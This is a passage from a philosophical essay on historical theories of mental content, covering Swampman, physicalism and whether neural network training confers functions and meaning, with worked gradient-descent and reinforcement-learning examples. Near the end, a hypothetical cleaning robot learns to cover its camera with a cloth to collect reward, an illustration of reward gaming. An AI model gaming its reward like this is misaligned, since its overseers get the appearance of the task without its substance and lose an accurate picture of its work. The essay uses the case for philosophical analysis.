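Tye suggested in 1998 that Swampman could gain content without selection or learning, from whatever his states track while he is doing well in his surroundings. Peters objects by imagining a creature that avoids certain harmless animals. Avoiding them only wastes energy, so on Tye's view the creature's state does not represent them. If the animals then catch a disease that would kill the creature, avoiding them becomes beneficial and the state comes to represent them, although nothing in the creature has changed. Peters finds it incredible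 that a creature could become conscious this way. A change in content is easier to believe, since many philosophers already think that content depends on what is outside the head.

Even if Swampman needs only a few hours to acquire thoughts, the wait is awkward for historical theorists. He might say "I'm thirsty" at breakfast and mean nothing by it, then say it at lunch and mean it. Richmond adds that we could send him to the laboratory before breakfast and get the same results. He also asks why these theories include millions of years of evolution if a few hours of learning can provide the whole explanation. Historical theorists can answer that either may be enough, and that a newborn animal's innate responses come from evolution alone.

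Millikan thinks that evolution is needed to determine how an individual's learning fixes what his thoughts refer to. Swampman's capacity to learn is as accidental as the rest of him, so on her view a morning's practice would not give him thoughts. A neural network's learning procedure did not evolve either, so if Millikan is right, training can give the network content only if something else gives that procedure a function.

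## Does dependence on history bring in something non-physical?

Davidson and Swampman have bodies that match atom for atom, yet Davidson, Millikan and Papineau hold that Swampman at first has no thoughts. This can look incompatible with physicalism, the view that everything is physical or depends entirely on what is physical. If the two bodies are physically identical but differ in what they mean, then meaning seems to be something beyond the physical facts about them. The same would apply to two computers with identical circuits and voltages if only one had the right history.

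Physicalism allows for physical facts about the past and about things outside the body, but this argument works only if there are none.

### What physicalism requires

Philosophers usually express this kind of dependence in terms of supervenience. Properties of one kind supervene on properties of another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* borrows David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. Two such pictures cannot differ in symmetry or clutter unless their dots differ somewhere.

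For content, there are two theses to compare. A possible world, in what follows, is a complete way that things could have been.

- Local supervenience: if two systems are physically the same now, from the skin or casing inwards, their states have the same content.
- Global supervenience: if two possible worlds are physically the same throughout, including their pasts, the states in them have the same content.

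Historical theories conflict with the local thesis but not with the global one. If two worlds match physically at every place and time, the same rabbits escaped the same dogs in both, and the same children learned from the same animals. A theory that bases content on such events must assign the same contents in both.

Physicalism requires only the global thesis. On the encyclopedia's definition, physicalism is true of our world if no world could match ours in every physical respect but differ in some other. This definition is slightly too strict, since a physicalist can allow that some world copies ours physically and also contains a non-physical experience that affects nothing. Frank Jackson therefore restricted the definition to physical copies with nothing added.

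The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that global supervenience is too weak. Suppose a world differs physically from ours only in having one more ammonia molecule in Saturn's rings. Because the two worlds are not physically identical, global supervenience allows any mental difference between them, even that nobody in the other world has a mind. One reply is that we know from our general knowledge of the world that molecules near Saturn have no effect on who thinks what, and we should not expect physicalism to imply it.

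Terence Horgan responded by comparing regions of space and time instead of whole worlds. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* explains, the region has to be large enough to include whatever surroundings a state depends on. A historical theorist can extend the region back in time to include the animal's learning and its ancestors. The extra molecule then makes no difference to what a rabbit's neurons mean, unless it affected which rabbits survived.

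### Banknotes, footprints and sunburn

Many ordinary properties depend on the past, and nobody thinks they are non-physical. In *Intentionality and Naturalism*, Stich and Laurence (1994) imagine a counterfeiter who copies a $100 bill atom for atom. The copy is not a genuine bill, because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing did not make it. Similarly, a hollow in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, even if the wind could have left an identical hollow. Natural kinds can depend on history too. Stich and Laurence think that a molecule found on Mars that exactly matched HIV would not be HIV unless it shared an ancestor with the virus on Earth.

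Davidson used the example of sunburn to argue that a state of the body can depend on something outside it. Skin is sunburned only if the sun burned it, so someone else's skin could be in exactly the same condition for another reason and not be sunburned. Sunburn is still a state of the skin. Similarly, a belief can be a state of the brain even though we identify it partly by its relation to water or to a friend's face. Davidson concluded that physical duplicates can differ in what they think, but that they are still physically different in one respect, because they have different causal histories.

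Stich and Laurence go further and claim that content does not supervene on the physical even globally. They describe a world that matches ours as it is right now but began a few seconds ago, with ready-made fossils and starlight already on its way to earth. Laurence has beliefs about Julius Caesar, but his counterpart in the new world has none, because no Caesar ever lived there. But the two worlds match only at the present moment. Their histories differ, and Caesar's having lived in only one of them is surely a physical difference. The example refutes global supervenience only if we leave the past out of the physical facts.

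A critic could accept all of this and still object to sunburn as a model for meaning. Skin burned by a lamp hurts and peels just as much, so whether the sun caused the burn makes no difference to what the skin does next. If content is like that, it is physical but seems to have no effect on what a system does.

### Does historical content cause anything?

A soprano's high notes can shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings plays no part in breaking it. Dretske used this example, quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, to show what a theory of meaning has to explain. We normally think that the content of a belief does matter to behaviour. Ana, for example, goes to the fridge because she believes there is milk in it. But her muscles respond to the present state of her nerves, and a duplicate of Ana with no past would walk to the fridge too.

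Hundertmark lists Saidel, Polger, Bickhard and Bauer among the critics who say that historical theories make content epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) discusses a passage in which Dretske illustrates this worry with a brick from Hoboken that breaks a window. Where the brick came from does not help to explain why the window broke.

Even if critics are right that content fixed by history is causally irrelevant to behavior, it does not follow that content is non-physical, since a historical property such as coming from Hoboken is physical. But Dretske could not dismiss the objection, because he thought we should reject any theory on which a thing's meaning is causally irrelevant to what it does.

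Dretske's answer relies on the difference, described earlier, between triggering and structuring causes. If a duke stands up when the queen enters the room, her entry is the triggering cause, and a structuring cause explains why believing that she has come in makes him stand rather than sit or whistle. Dretske held that when we explain behaviour by someone's reasons, we are always looking for a structuring cause. He also took behaviour to be the whole process in which an inner state C causes a movement M. The past can explain why C causes M, and according to Dretske the same past gives C its content.

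Ludwig (1993) makes several objections in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*. One is that if you became convinced that you had existed for only five minutes, you would still be comfortable explaining what you did by your reasons, so such explanations don't seem to be about what you learned long ago. This objection relies on much the same intuition as Swampman, but Ludwig's case doesn't depend on it.

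He also points out that one belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted him may hit you, insult you back, quietly plan your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Conditioning can link a rat's inner state to pressing a bar, but the belief about the insult isn't for producing any one movement. Dretske could say that learning recruits a belief to work in combination with other states, but he would then need to explain how simple rewards could produce such a flexible role.

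Ludwig's main objection is about the order of events. On Dretske's theory, C represents that the light is on only once learning has made C a cause of pressing the bar. So the content of C cannot be what made C a cause of pressing. What did so was C's earlier correlation with the light, before C had any content. We can see the problem by putting Dretske's definition of content into the explanation that it is supposed to provide:

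C causes M because [C causes some movement because C indicated that the light was on].

The words in brackets already include a statement that C causes a movement, which was the thing to be explained.

This criticism seems right when applied to the claim that content is itself a structuring cause, but a weaker claim survives it. A doctor who says that a mark on someone's arm is a vaccination scar explains how the mark got there, although being a vaccination scar is not what made the mark. Likewise, saying that C represents the light may be a brief way of saying how C came to control the bar-pressing. Ludwig considers a similar reply and asks why we would not simply mention the past correlations. For most human beliefs, we can't, because nobody knows them. Ana learned about milk and fridges through thousands of episodes that she has forgotten, and the content of her belief sums up their result.

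Another common complaint is that Dretske explains only why states of a certain type lead to movements of a certain type, when we wanted to know what content contributes to a particular movement. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) tries to answer this complaint by extending Dretske's non-reductive account of behaviour to mental states.

Stich and Laurence think there is less to worry about. Suppose an original Picasso sculpture falls on a man and kills him. Being crushed by an original Picasso caused his death, even though a perfect copy would also have killed him. For anyone who insists that the property itself must do the causing, they define a substitute for each belief. The substitute for believing that there is milk in the fridge is a property shared by everyone who believes this and by all their present physical duplicates. Swampman has the substitute for each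 of Davidson's beliefs, and nothing prevents these substitutes from causing behaviour. But the substitutes are not contents, so this reply leaves content itself without a causal role.

Perhaps we have described behaviour too narrowly. A woman running away from a rhino and a woman running for an Olympic medal may move their legs in the same way, but they are doing different things. Lalor argues on similar grounds that the causal powers of a belief or desire are not all in the head. He imagines a man called Thrifty Theo who wants briquettes for his grill but may not know they are made of compressed coal dust. Theo finds a dealer in the phone book, and the dealer sells him what people there call briquettes. If people used the word for something else, the same brain state would have got Theo something else.

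This is a good reason to think that the effects of a desire depend on more than the brain. But the phone book and the dealer exist now, and a Swamp-Theo with no past could use them just as well. The example therefore supports theories on which content depends on a person's present surroundings, but gives little support to theories that require a history of learning or selection.

Colin Allen's defence, which Lalor also discusses, gives history a larger explanatory role. A counterfeit $20 bill will buy as much as a real one, but only because the police keep most counterfeits out of circulation. If they did not, shops might stop accepting any bills. The fact that most bills are genuine therefore helps explain what any bill, real or fake, can buy. However, the comparison does not extend to Swampman. People accept a fake bill because they are used to real ones, but Swampman's brain would move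 his legs even if no other creature had ever existed.

### Where does "supposed to" come from?

A heart can fail and a belief can be wrong, but physics has no concept of failure or error. Feser (2010) traces this difficulty to early modern science. In the Aristotelian tradition, a kind of meaning or directedness is present throughout nature, in the functions of organs and even in basic causal regularities. Galileo, Descartes, Hobbes and Boyle removed this directedness from their conception of matter. Feser argues that materialists find intentionality hard to explain because they inherited this conception.

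The usual reply is that natural selection can supply the standard. The proposed reduction goes roughly like this:

A part is supposed to do F if and only if parts of its kind are there because earlier ones did F.

Nothing after "if and only if" mentions a purpose or a value. One might doubt that this is all "supposed to" means, since someone could know everything about ancestral hearts and still wonder why this heart *ought* to pump. Papineau accepts that selection creates no obligations, but a theory of content may not need any. When we say that a thermometer reads two degrees too high, we are comparing its reading with the temperature, not blaming it. Similarly, a belief is false if the world does not meet a certain condition, and a theory of content has to specify that condition. Why anyone should care about having true beliefs is a separate question that historical and functional theories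 both have to answer.

A more serious problem is that the reduction as stated covers too much. Waves carry small pebbles off a beach and leave large ones, so the large pebbles are there because earlier large pebbles resisted the waves. But no pebble is *supposed* to resist the waves, and one that washes away has not malfunctioned. Requiring that the parts be copies of earlier ones would exclude pebbles, but philosophers who, like Garson, allow selection without copying cannot add this requirement. They need some other condition, for example that the parts belong to a system whose other parts depend on them. Any such condition can be entirely physical, but it is difficult to find one that matches our judgements about what can malfunction.

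### Does a designer make the account circular?

Kelly (2014), in *Saving Swampman's Mind*, describes Dretske's example of the "Twin Tercel", a duplicate car that materialises by chance in a scrapyard. Nobody designed its fuel gauge to show anything, so Dretske thought the gauge would not represent the fuel level even if it tracked the level perfectly. If brain states also got their functions only from a designer, explaining content by function would be circular, as we have seen.

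If a gauge got its content from its designer's intentions, that would not make the content non-physical, because the designer and her intentions may be as physical as the gauge. But we would then have to ask what gives her intentions their content. Natural selection stops this regress because it has no intentions whose content we would need to explain.

A thing's history can include someone's intentions without those intentions being part of what makes it the thing it is. A man may lie on a beach for hours because he wants a tan, but his burn is sunburn because the sun caused it, and it would still be sunburn if he had fallen asleep there by accident. His intention only explains how he came to be in the sun. A banknote, however, is genuine partly because of an intention, since the people who issued it must have meant to issue money as well as having the authority to do so.

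Suppose a breeder keeps only the dogs that come when she whistles, until all her dogs have brains that respond to whistles. If their brain states get their content from the fact that responding to whistles led to dogs being kept, her plans are as inessential as the sunbather's. The same content would have arisen on a hillside where only the dogs that answered a whistle escaped the wolves. If the content depends instead on what she wanted the brain states to represent, the theory is circular. Training a machine could fit either description, depending on whether the machine's states get their functions from the training process or from its developers' intentions.

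### How much of the past does physics require?

Physicalists are allowed to count the past among the physical facts. Pruss (2024), in *Physicalism, consciousness and history*, argues that they probably have to. His argument is about consciousness and uses the relativity of simultaneity. According to special relativity, observers who are moving relative to one another can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and none of them is mistaken. Each has a different frame of reference. The argument goes as follows:

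1. Suppose that physicalism is true and that the past is no part of what makes up a conscious state. Presumably the future isn't either, so the state consists only of how the brain is at an instant.
2. It would then be possible for a human-like being, Alice, to exist and be conscious for just one instant in some frame F.
3. In any other frame, Alice lasts longer than an instant, but only a two-dimensional slice of her exists at each time.
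4. A two-dimensional slice of a brain cannot support consciousness, so Alice is conscious only in F.
5. But whether someone is conscious does not depend on the frame of reference.

Since step 5 contradicts step 4, Pruss concludes that if physicalism is true, conscious states depend partly on the past. Adding the premise that conscious states do not depend on the past would make this an argument against physicalism, but Pruss says he is not very confident of that premise.

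A parallel argument seems to work for content, since whether a thought is about cats should not depend on how fast an observer is moving. But the argument requires only a very short past. Light crosses a brain 15 centimetres long in half a nanosecond, so events in the brain that are simultaneous in any given frame happen within half a nanosecond of one another in the brain's rest frame. If Alice lasted slightly longer than that, there would be a time in every frame at which her whole brain existed. Swampman would therefore have enough of a past almost as soon as the lightning had struck.

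The argument may not show even that much. Alice consists of a collection of events that is the same in every frame, although which of them are simultaneous varies. A physicalist could say that the whole collection makes Alice conscious, so whether she is conscious does not depend on the frame. Most functionalists would agree anyway that thinking takes time, because one state has to cause another. Relativity gives them no reason to accept that it also takes years of learning or a long line of ancestors.

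### Is computation relative to an observer?

Searle has a similar objection to functional accounts, at least those that treat the mind as a computer. On these accounts, content depends on a machine's present workings, but in his view a machine computes only relative to someone who interprets it. If so, explaining minds by computation already presupposes a mind to do the interpreting.

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, asks whether brains really compute. He summarized his answer in an exchange in The New York Review of Books. He had meant the Chinese Room to show that syntax is not enough for meaning, and he now added that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", meaning that nothing in the physics of a chip makes one voltage a 1 and another a 0. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), a reply to these arguments, points out that this differs from his earlier claim, since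 he now doubts whether a machine objectively has symbols at all.

Preston distinguishes two arguments for this. One is that we can interpret almost any object as running almost any program. Searle said that even the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. *Searle's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reconstructs him as first inferring that anything can run a program from the fact that many different materials can. This does not follow, any more than it follows that a feather can hold a door open because many other things can.

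The wall seems to run a program only because we chose the labels afterwards. Suppose someone puts two nickels into Block's Coke machine, so that it goes from S1 to S2 and back to S1. The wall will meanwhile have been in three different molecular states, and we can call the first and third "S1" and the second "S2". But if someone had put a dime into the machine while it was in S2, it *would have* produced a Coke and a nickel. Nothing in the wall corresponds to this. If we require a system to have the right dispositions as well as the right sequence of states, the wall is not running the program, whatever we call its states.

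According to Preston, Searle thought that restrictions like this were no help, because "the really deep problem is that syntax is essentially an observer-relative notion". Searle's point has some merit, as illustrated by a simple electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
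| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If a high voltage means 1, the gate computes "and", because its output is 1 only when both inputs are. If a low voltage means 1, the same gate computes "or". So its voltages alone do not determine which it computes. But the first two columns do not depend on anyone's interpretation. The output would still be high only when both inputs were, even if nobody observed it.

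Functional theories of content can therefore appeal to causal organisation without relying on how ones and zeros are assigned. Suppose the gate controls a lift, and each of its two inputs is high only when a different door is shut. The lift then moves only when both doors are shut. The connections to the doors and the motor give the output a definite role, under either reading of the table. A gate without such connections is in the same position as the unconnected network described earlier.

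Searle's own theory also depends on causes that are independent of observers. According to Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *Searle*, he holds that minds emerge from the activity of many neurons, none of which has a mind, and that anything else that causes minds must duplicate the brain's specific causal powers. Searle must hold that these powers don't depend on an interpreter, or his theory would face the problem he finds in computation. But if it is an objective fact that one neuron makes another fire, it is also an objective fact that one transistor switches another on.

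Searle and functionalists still disagree about which causal powers matter. Searle thinks that they may depend on what the brain is made of, while functionalists think that the organisation of causes and effects is enough. Searle does not say what the brain's chemistry contributes to making a thought be about snow, so the comparison with photosynthesis does not show that he is right.

Searle also disagrees with historical theorists. He holds that meanings are in the head because, in words Davidson quotes, "there is nowhere else for them to be". Swampman's head has all the causal powers of Davidson's, so on Searle's view he should have thoughts as soon as he forms. This view avoids the charge that content depends on anything beyond the present body, but it doesn't explain how a brain's causal powers could make one of its states be about something far away.

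## Does training count as the right kind of history?

Unlike Swampman, a trained neural network has a past that shaped it. On most historical theories, its states can have content only if training is the kind of past that gives its parts functions. Functions alone wouldn't settle what the states are about, or even whether they are about anything, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but isn't about blood.

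### Does the history have to be biological?

If only biological evolution could produce functions, training could not give them to a language model. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, conclude that the abilities of language models would be hard to explain with a theory of content based solely on evolutionary history.

Most current theories are less strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theorists usually hold that functions arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process". Of the theories compared earlier, only Neander's leaves learning out of its definition of functions. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes that the standard examples of functions are biological, but still applies ideas from teleosemantics to AI.

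Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible. According to Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Dretske's reason was that intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks in his 1988 book. The argument fits a thermostat, whose responses are all in place when it leaves the factory. But engineers leave a neural network's responses to training, so the network can be both artificial and a product of learning.

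Millikan's theory is harder to satisfy, because she thinks that learning can fix content only if the capacity to learn has a function of its own. The usual training procedure didn't evolve, but researchers copied it from one another because it had reduced errors in earlier networks. Millikan accepts cultural selection, so she could say that the procedure has the function of producing networks that make few errors. The parts of a new network might then get functions from the procedure, as a chameleon's new shade of brown gets its function from the mechanism that produced it. This defence doesn't depend on whether the changes inside the network are themselves a kind of selection, which matters a great deal to philosophers who treat learning as selection within one lifetime.

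### One step of training

Suppose a very simple classifier has to decide whether a picture shows a panda. Its input x is 1 if there is a black patch around an eye and 0 if there isn't. It has one weight, w, and the probability it gives to "panda" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx)).

The label y is 1 if the picture shows a panda and 0 if it doesn't. When y is 1, a standard measure of the error is −ln p, which shrinks as p approaches 1. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as w increases. For this classifier it is (p − y)x.

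At first w = 0, so p = 0.5 for any picture. The first training picture has a patch and shows a panda, so x = 1, y = 1 and the gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. The learning rate, a number that the engineers choose in advance, controls the size of the step. If it is 0.5, then

new w = old w − learning rate × gradient = 0 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

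The classifier now gives the same picture a probability of about 0.56. This procedure is called gradient descent. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes the same procedure for much larger networks, where the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for each weight.

The weight went up because a higher weight reduces the error. If the label had been 0, the gradient would have been +0.5 and the weight would have fallen to −0.25. Later pictures can undo the change. If the second picture shows a badger with a patch around its eye, the gradient is about 0.56, and w falls from 0.25 to about −0.03. The weight will stay well above zero only if most of the pictures with patches show pandas. If nine in ten do, the weight will eventually hover around 2.2, where p is 0.9.

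### Selection or adjustment?

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they leave. We could train the panda classifier this way by making three copies, with weights of −0.25, 0 and 0.25, and showing them all the first picture. They would give "panda" probabilities of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.56. We would then throw away the first two and make new copies of the third, with small random changes. The surviving weight would be 0.25, the same as after one step of gradient descent.

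But gradient descent adjusted only one classifier. A selected-effect function depends on what earlier things did, and when w first became 0.25, no classifier with that weight had done anything. The weight had this value because of a calculation about what it *would* do. This seems more like tightening one piano string until it sounds right than like trying several strings and keeping the best.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats gradient descent as a form of selection in which the network is what changes and its current weights are its state. It acknowledges the objection that the variation isn't completely random, because the gradient biases it. In the most common version of gradient descent, chance enters mainly through the choice of training examples at each step.

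In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that this difference doesn't matter. In their view, language models undergo artificial selection. Sets of weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, just as traits that increase fitness do, and the function of a set of weights depends on how it helps to reduce the error. Changes to weights aren't random, as mutations are, but in both cases an optimisation process gives a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

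Variation doesn't have to be random for selection to confer functions. If mutations had tended to be useful, our hearts would still be here because earlier hearts pumped blood. But "a clear sense of a goal" isn't enough to confer functions. A ball rolling into a valley also moves so as to reduce a quantity, its height, and it rolls back if someone pushes it up the slope, but it doesn't malfunction if it gets stuck halfway down. To show that training confers functions, we need to show that weights are there because of what they did, and not just that the process tends towards a minimum.

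Later in training, once w is 0.25, the classifier uses that weight on the next picture, and the result affects whether the weight stays roughly where it is. Butlin describes this process in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Certain patterns of activation come to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training tends to preserve the combinations of weights that lead from those patterns to the answer "panda". This is close to the selection without copying that Garson allows.

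Parts of a single network also compete with each other. Suppose we give the panda classifier a second input, set to 1 or −1 by a coin toss. If most pictures with eye patches show pandas, the weight on the eye patch will grow, while the weight on the coin toss will fluctuate around zero. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares training with a theory on which selection in the brain acts first on connections between neurons and then on groups of neurons. In a network with more weights than it needs, gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens others.

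| Process | What varies | What happens to variants that do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Traits in a population | Their bearers leave fewer offspring |
| Neural selection | Connections in one brain | The brain weakens or loses them |
| Gradient descent | Weights in one network over time | Later steps change them |
| Reinforcement learning | Actions that one system tries | The system takes them less often |

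Not everything that survives training has a function. If no training picture had an eye patch, x would always be 0, and so would the weight's gradient. The weight would keep whatever value it started with, because it never made any difference. Evolution also leaves behind things that do nothing. In a *dialogue on what it means for something to have a function*, one participant uses junk DNA to show that there must be more to having a function than having evolved. A weight has a function only if it would probably have changed had it not helped to reduce the error.

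With this condition, the case for counting gradient descent as selection is fairly strong. The first change to a weight gives it no function, but the weight plausibly gains one over thousands of later steps that could have reversed the change and didn't. A theorist can still require a population whose members are copied, but this would exclude much of the animal learning that historical theories set out to include. Conditioning in Dretske's rat, for example, also strengthened a link gradually within a single animal.

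*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different difficulty. Teleosemantics explains content by appeal to mechanisms that already have the right history and use the states in question. Using it to explain how representation first arises therefore seems to assume the kind of organisation whose origin we wanted to explain. An untrained network has random weights, so no part of it yet has the function of using any state. This would be a serious problem if selection had to favour states for their content. But the early steps of training need only ordinary causes and effects, as did the first rabbit's freezing at the sight of a dog. The layers that produce a pattern and the layers that respond to it change together, and both can acquire functions in the process.

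### Learning from rewards

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct output for each input. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero, and its actions affect which situations it encounters next. Butlin discusses a system that learned to play Atari games this way, with the game score as its reward.

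The system estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves this estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there according to its current estimates, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player has to pick up a key, which earns nothing, and then open a door, which earns 10 points. Both estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update covers half the difference. The first time the system opens the door, the difference is 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25.

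The game-playing system now tends to pick up keys because of what picking up keys led to during training. It tried various actions, and the successful ones became more likely, so the worry that there were never any actual variants to select among is much weaker here. Pre-training a language model is more like training AlexNet, since the text supplies the correct next word. Fine-tuning with rewards is closer to how the game-playing system was trained, because the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

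Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning makes a system an agent, because no other kind of training teaches it to act for the sake of later results. AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures but pursues no goal, much as a heart has a function but isn't an agent. This is a reason to be careful about attributing desires to AlexNet, but not to deny that its parts have functions.

### Applying the theory to word embeddings

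A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model. One version of Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, learns embeddings by predicting a missing word from the words around it. Given "the ___ purred on the sofa", it adjusts the numbers for the surrounding words to make "cat" more probable. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

Word2vec embeddings are a convenient case for a historical theory because they are themselves weights, so training has corrected the representational vehicles directly. The activations in a larger network are computed anew for each input and would have to get their functions from the weights that produce them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe both stored embeddings and activations in modern language models, which start with a stored embedding for each word and then change it, layer by layer, to take account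 of the words that came before.

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a version of the theory in which a representation's content depends on its consumer, the mechanism that uses it. In Word2vec, the natural candidate for the consumer is the step that predicts the missing word, and an embedding helps that step only if it fits the contexts in which its word appears. Mallory concludes that embeddings describe facts about those contexts. They are also what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, as a bee's dance indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there.

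Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's requirement that changes in a representation correspond to changes in what it represents. In a standard example, given by Goldstein and Levinstein, the difference between the embeddings for "king" and "man" is similar to the difference between those for "queen" and "woman". If "he" tends to appear near the male words and "she" near the female ones, similar changes in the embeddings correspond to similar changes in context. On Mallory's account, the embeddings represent where words appear rather than things such as kings.

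An abstract from Umeå University for a talk on the same algorithm mentions two debates the approach has to address: how to identify the vehicles in a neural network, and what role people's intentions play in determining the functions of artefacts.

### Are the functions merely derived?

A loaded stapler that won't staple is defective, and *Functions From Regulation* (2004) explains this by its designer's intentions. Engineers also choose a network's training data, learning rate and measure of error. If the network's functions come from the engineers' intentions, as the stapler's come from its designer's, then any content based on those functions is derived.

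Dennett's *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) answers this objection with a drinks machine that he calls the "two-bitser". When someone in the United States puts in a quarter, the machine goes into a state, Q, and releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also causes Q, and we would say that the machine has mistaken the slug for a quarter. Suppose a company in Panama then installs the machine because it works with the local quarter-balboa, which has the same size and weight as a quarter. Q now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and an American quarter causes an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what Q *really* means beyond the job people chose the machine to do.

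Many philosophers would accept this about a drinks machine but deny it about a person. Dennett argues that we are in the same position as the machine. He imagines someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule in which she will hibernate. The robot has to find energy and deal with dangers she can't foresee, so it needs to make its own plans. Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that the robot's is derived, however clever it is. But natural selection built us as what Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines" for our genes, so Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

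The obvious reply is that natural selection, unlike the robot's designer, has no wishes from which our intentionality could derive. This seems right if derived intentionality has to come from another intentional state. But it doesn't show that only organisms can have original intentionality. If we have it because a process without intentions gave us our functions, a network could have it too, as long as its functions come from the training process and not from what its engineers wanted.

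Other philosophers distinguish organisms from artefacts by whom their functions benefit. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) traces a long tradition that contrasts artefacts, whose purposes come from outside, with organisms, which seem to have purposes of their own. In the dialogue about functions, one participant suggests that a part has a function "for itself" when performing it benefits the system the part belongs to. A heart helps keep its owner alive, while a hammer benefits the carpenter. If someone started using the hammer only as a doorstop, there might be no deep fact about whether its function had changed, but most philosophers wouldn't want to say this about a heart.

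AlexNet doesn't benefit from recognising pandas, so it would fail this test. But evolved functions don't always benefit their bearers either. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, but its sting still has the function of defending the hive. We could count the hive or the bee's genes as the beneficiary, but then the benefit no longer has to go to the individual whose states are in question. It may matter a great deal for ethics whether anything can be good or bad for a network, but it is less clear why that should determine whether the network's states can be mistaken.

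Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply to Emma Borg, who holds that language models lack original intentionality although their outputs have meaning. They describe Alex, who can think that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned a language in which other people talk about quarks. Even her perceptions get their content from outside her, because evolution favoured perceptual systems that represent the things she perceives. If Alex still has real beliefs, Cappelen and Dever see no reason to deny that language models have beliefs just because the content comes from outside them.

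This argument treats content as derived whenever its source is outside the thinker. Alex's thought about quarks may well depend on what other people mean, but evolution doesn't mean anything, so the content of her perception isn't derived in the same way. The example shows that a thinker can depend on something outside her head and still have beliefs, but not that a network is more like Alex looking at a tree than like a road sign.

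### Functions that nobody intended

Engineers don't usually choose a network's weights one by one or know what each will do. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of such networks can't get functions from the engineers' intentions, because the engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about those components. If Hurshman is right and the components do have functions, those functions must come from somewhere else, and training is the natural candidate.

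Training sometimes favours the opposite of what people wanted. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt. The robot happens to cover the camera with a cloth, gets the reward, and after more training does this every morning. On a selected-effect account, whatever makes the robot reach for the cloth has the function of covering the camera, since it is there because covering the camera led to reward. The engineers' intentions explain why there was a reward, just as a breeder's plans explain why she kept the dogs that answered her whistle, but nobody intended this function.

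People's thoughts about pandas are as inessential to supervised learning as the breeder's plans, even though they determined which pictures have the label "panda", because the network would have learned the same weights if the labels had matched the pictures by accident. The labels have derived meaning, but the training process responds only to whether the network's output matches them.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defends an account based on intentions. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and a component has the function of doing whatever helps the system do that, even if nobody knows how the component works. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but on this account the minerals still had the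 function of forming them. A component of a network can also malfunction or misrepresent if it fails to make its usual contribution.

The account fits some ordinary judgements well. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. But content that depends on these functions is derived, because the functions depend on what people intend. The content can also vary with the user. If one person asks the chatbot for facts and another asks it for fairy tales, the same component might have a function in one conversation and lack it in the other.

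The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit researchers who study the insides of networks. These researchers want to predict failures and improve performance on current tasks, aims the abstract describes as largely ahistorical. This is true of much of their work, but the cleaning robot is a counterexample. Its deployment function is to clean, so on this account the mechanism that covers the camera contributes nothing. The engineers need to know what they rewarded in order to understand why the robot has that mechanism and what it is likely to do with a second camera.

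## Do a language model's internal states represent the world or only text?

Even if training gives functions to the parts of a language model, those functions might concern the world or only text. Suppose a pattern of activation occurs whenever a text describes a fire. On a historical account, the pattern is about fire if training kept it because it carried information about fires. If training kept it only because it helped the model predict words like "smoke" and "ash", it is about regularities in text.

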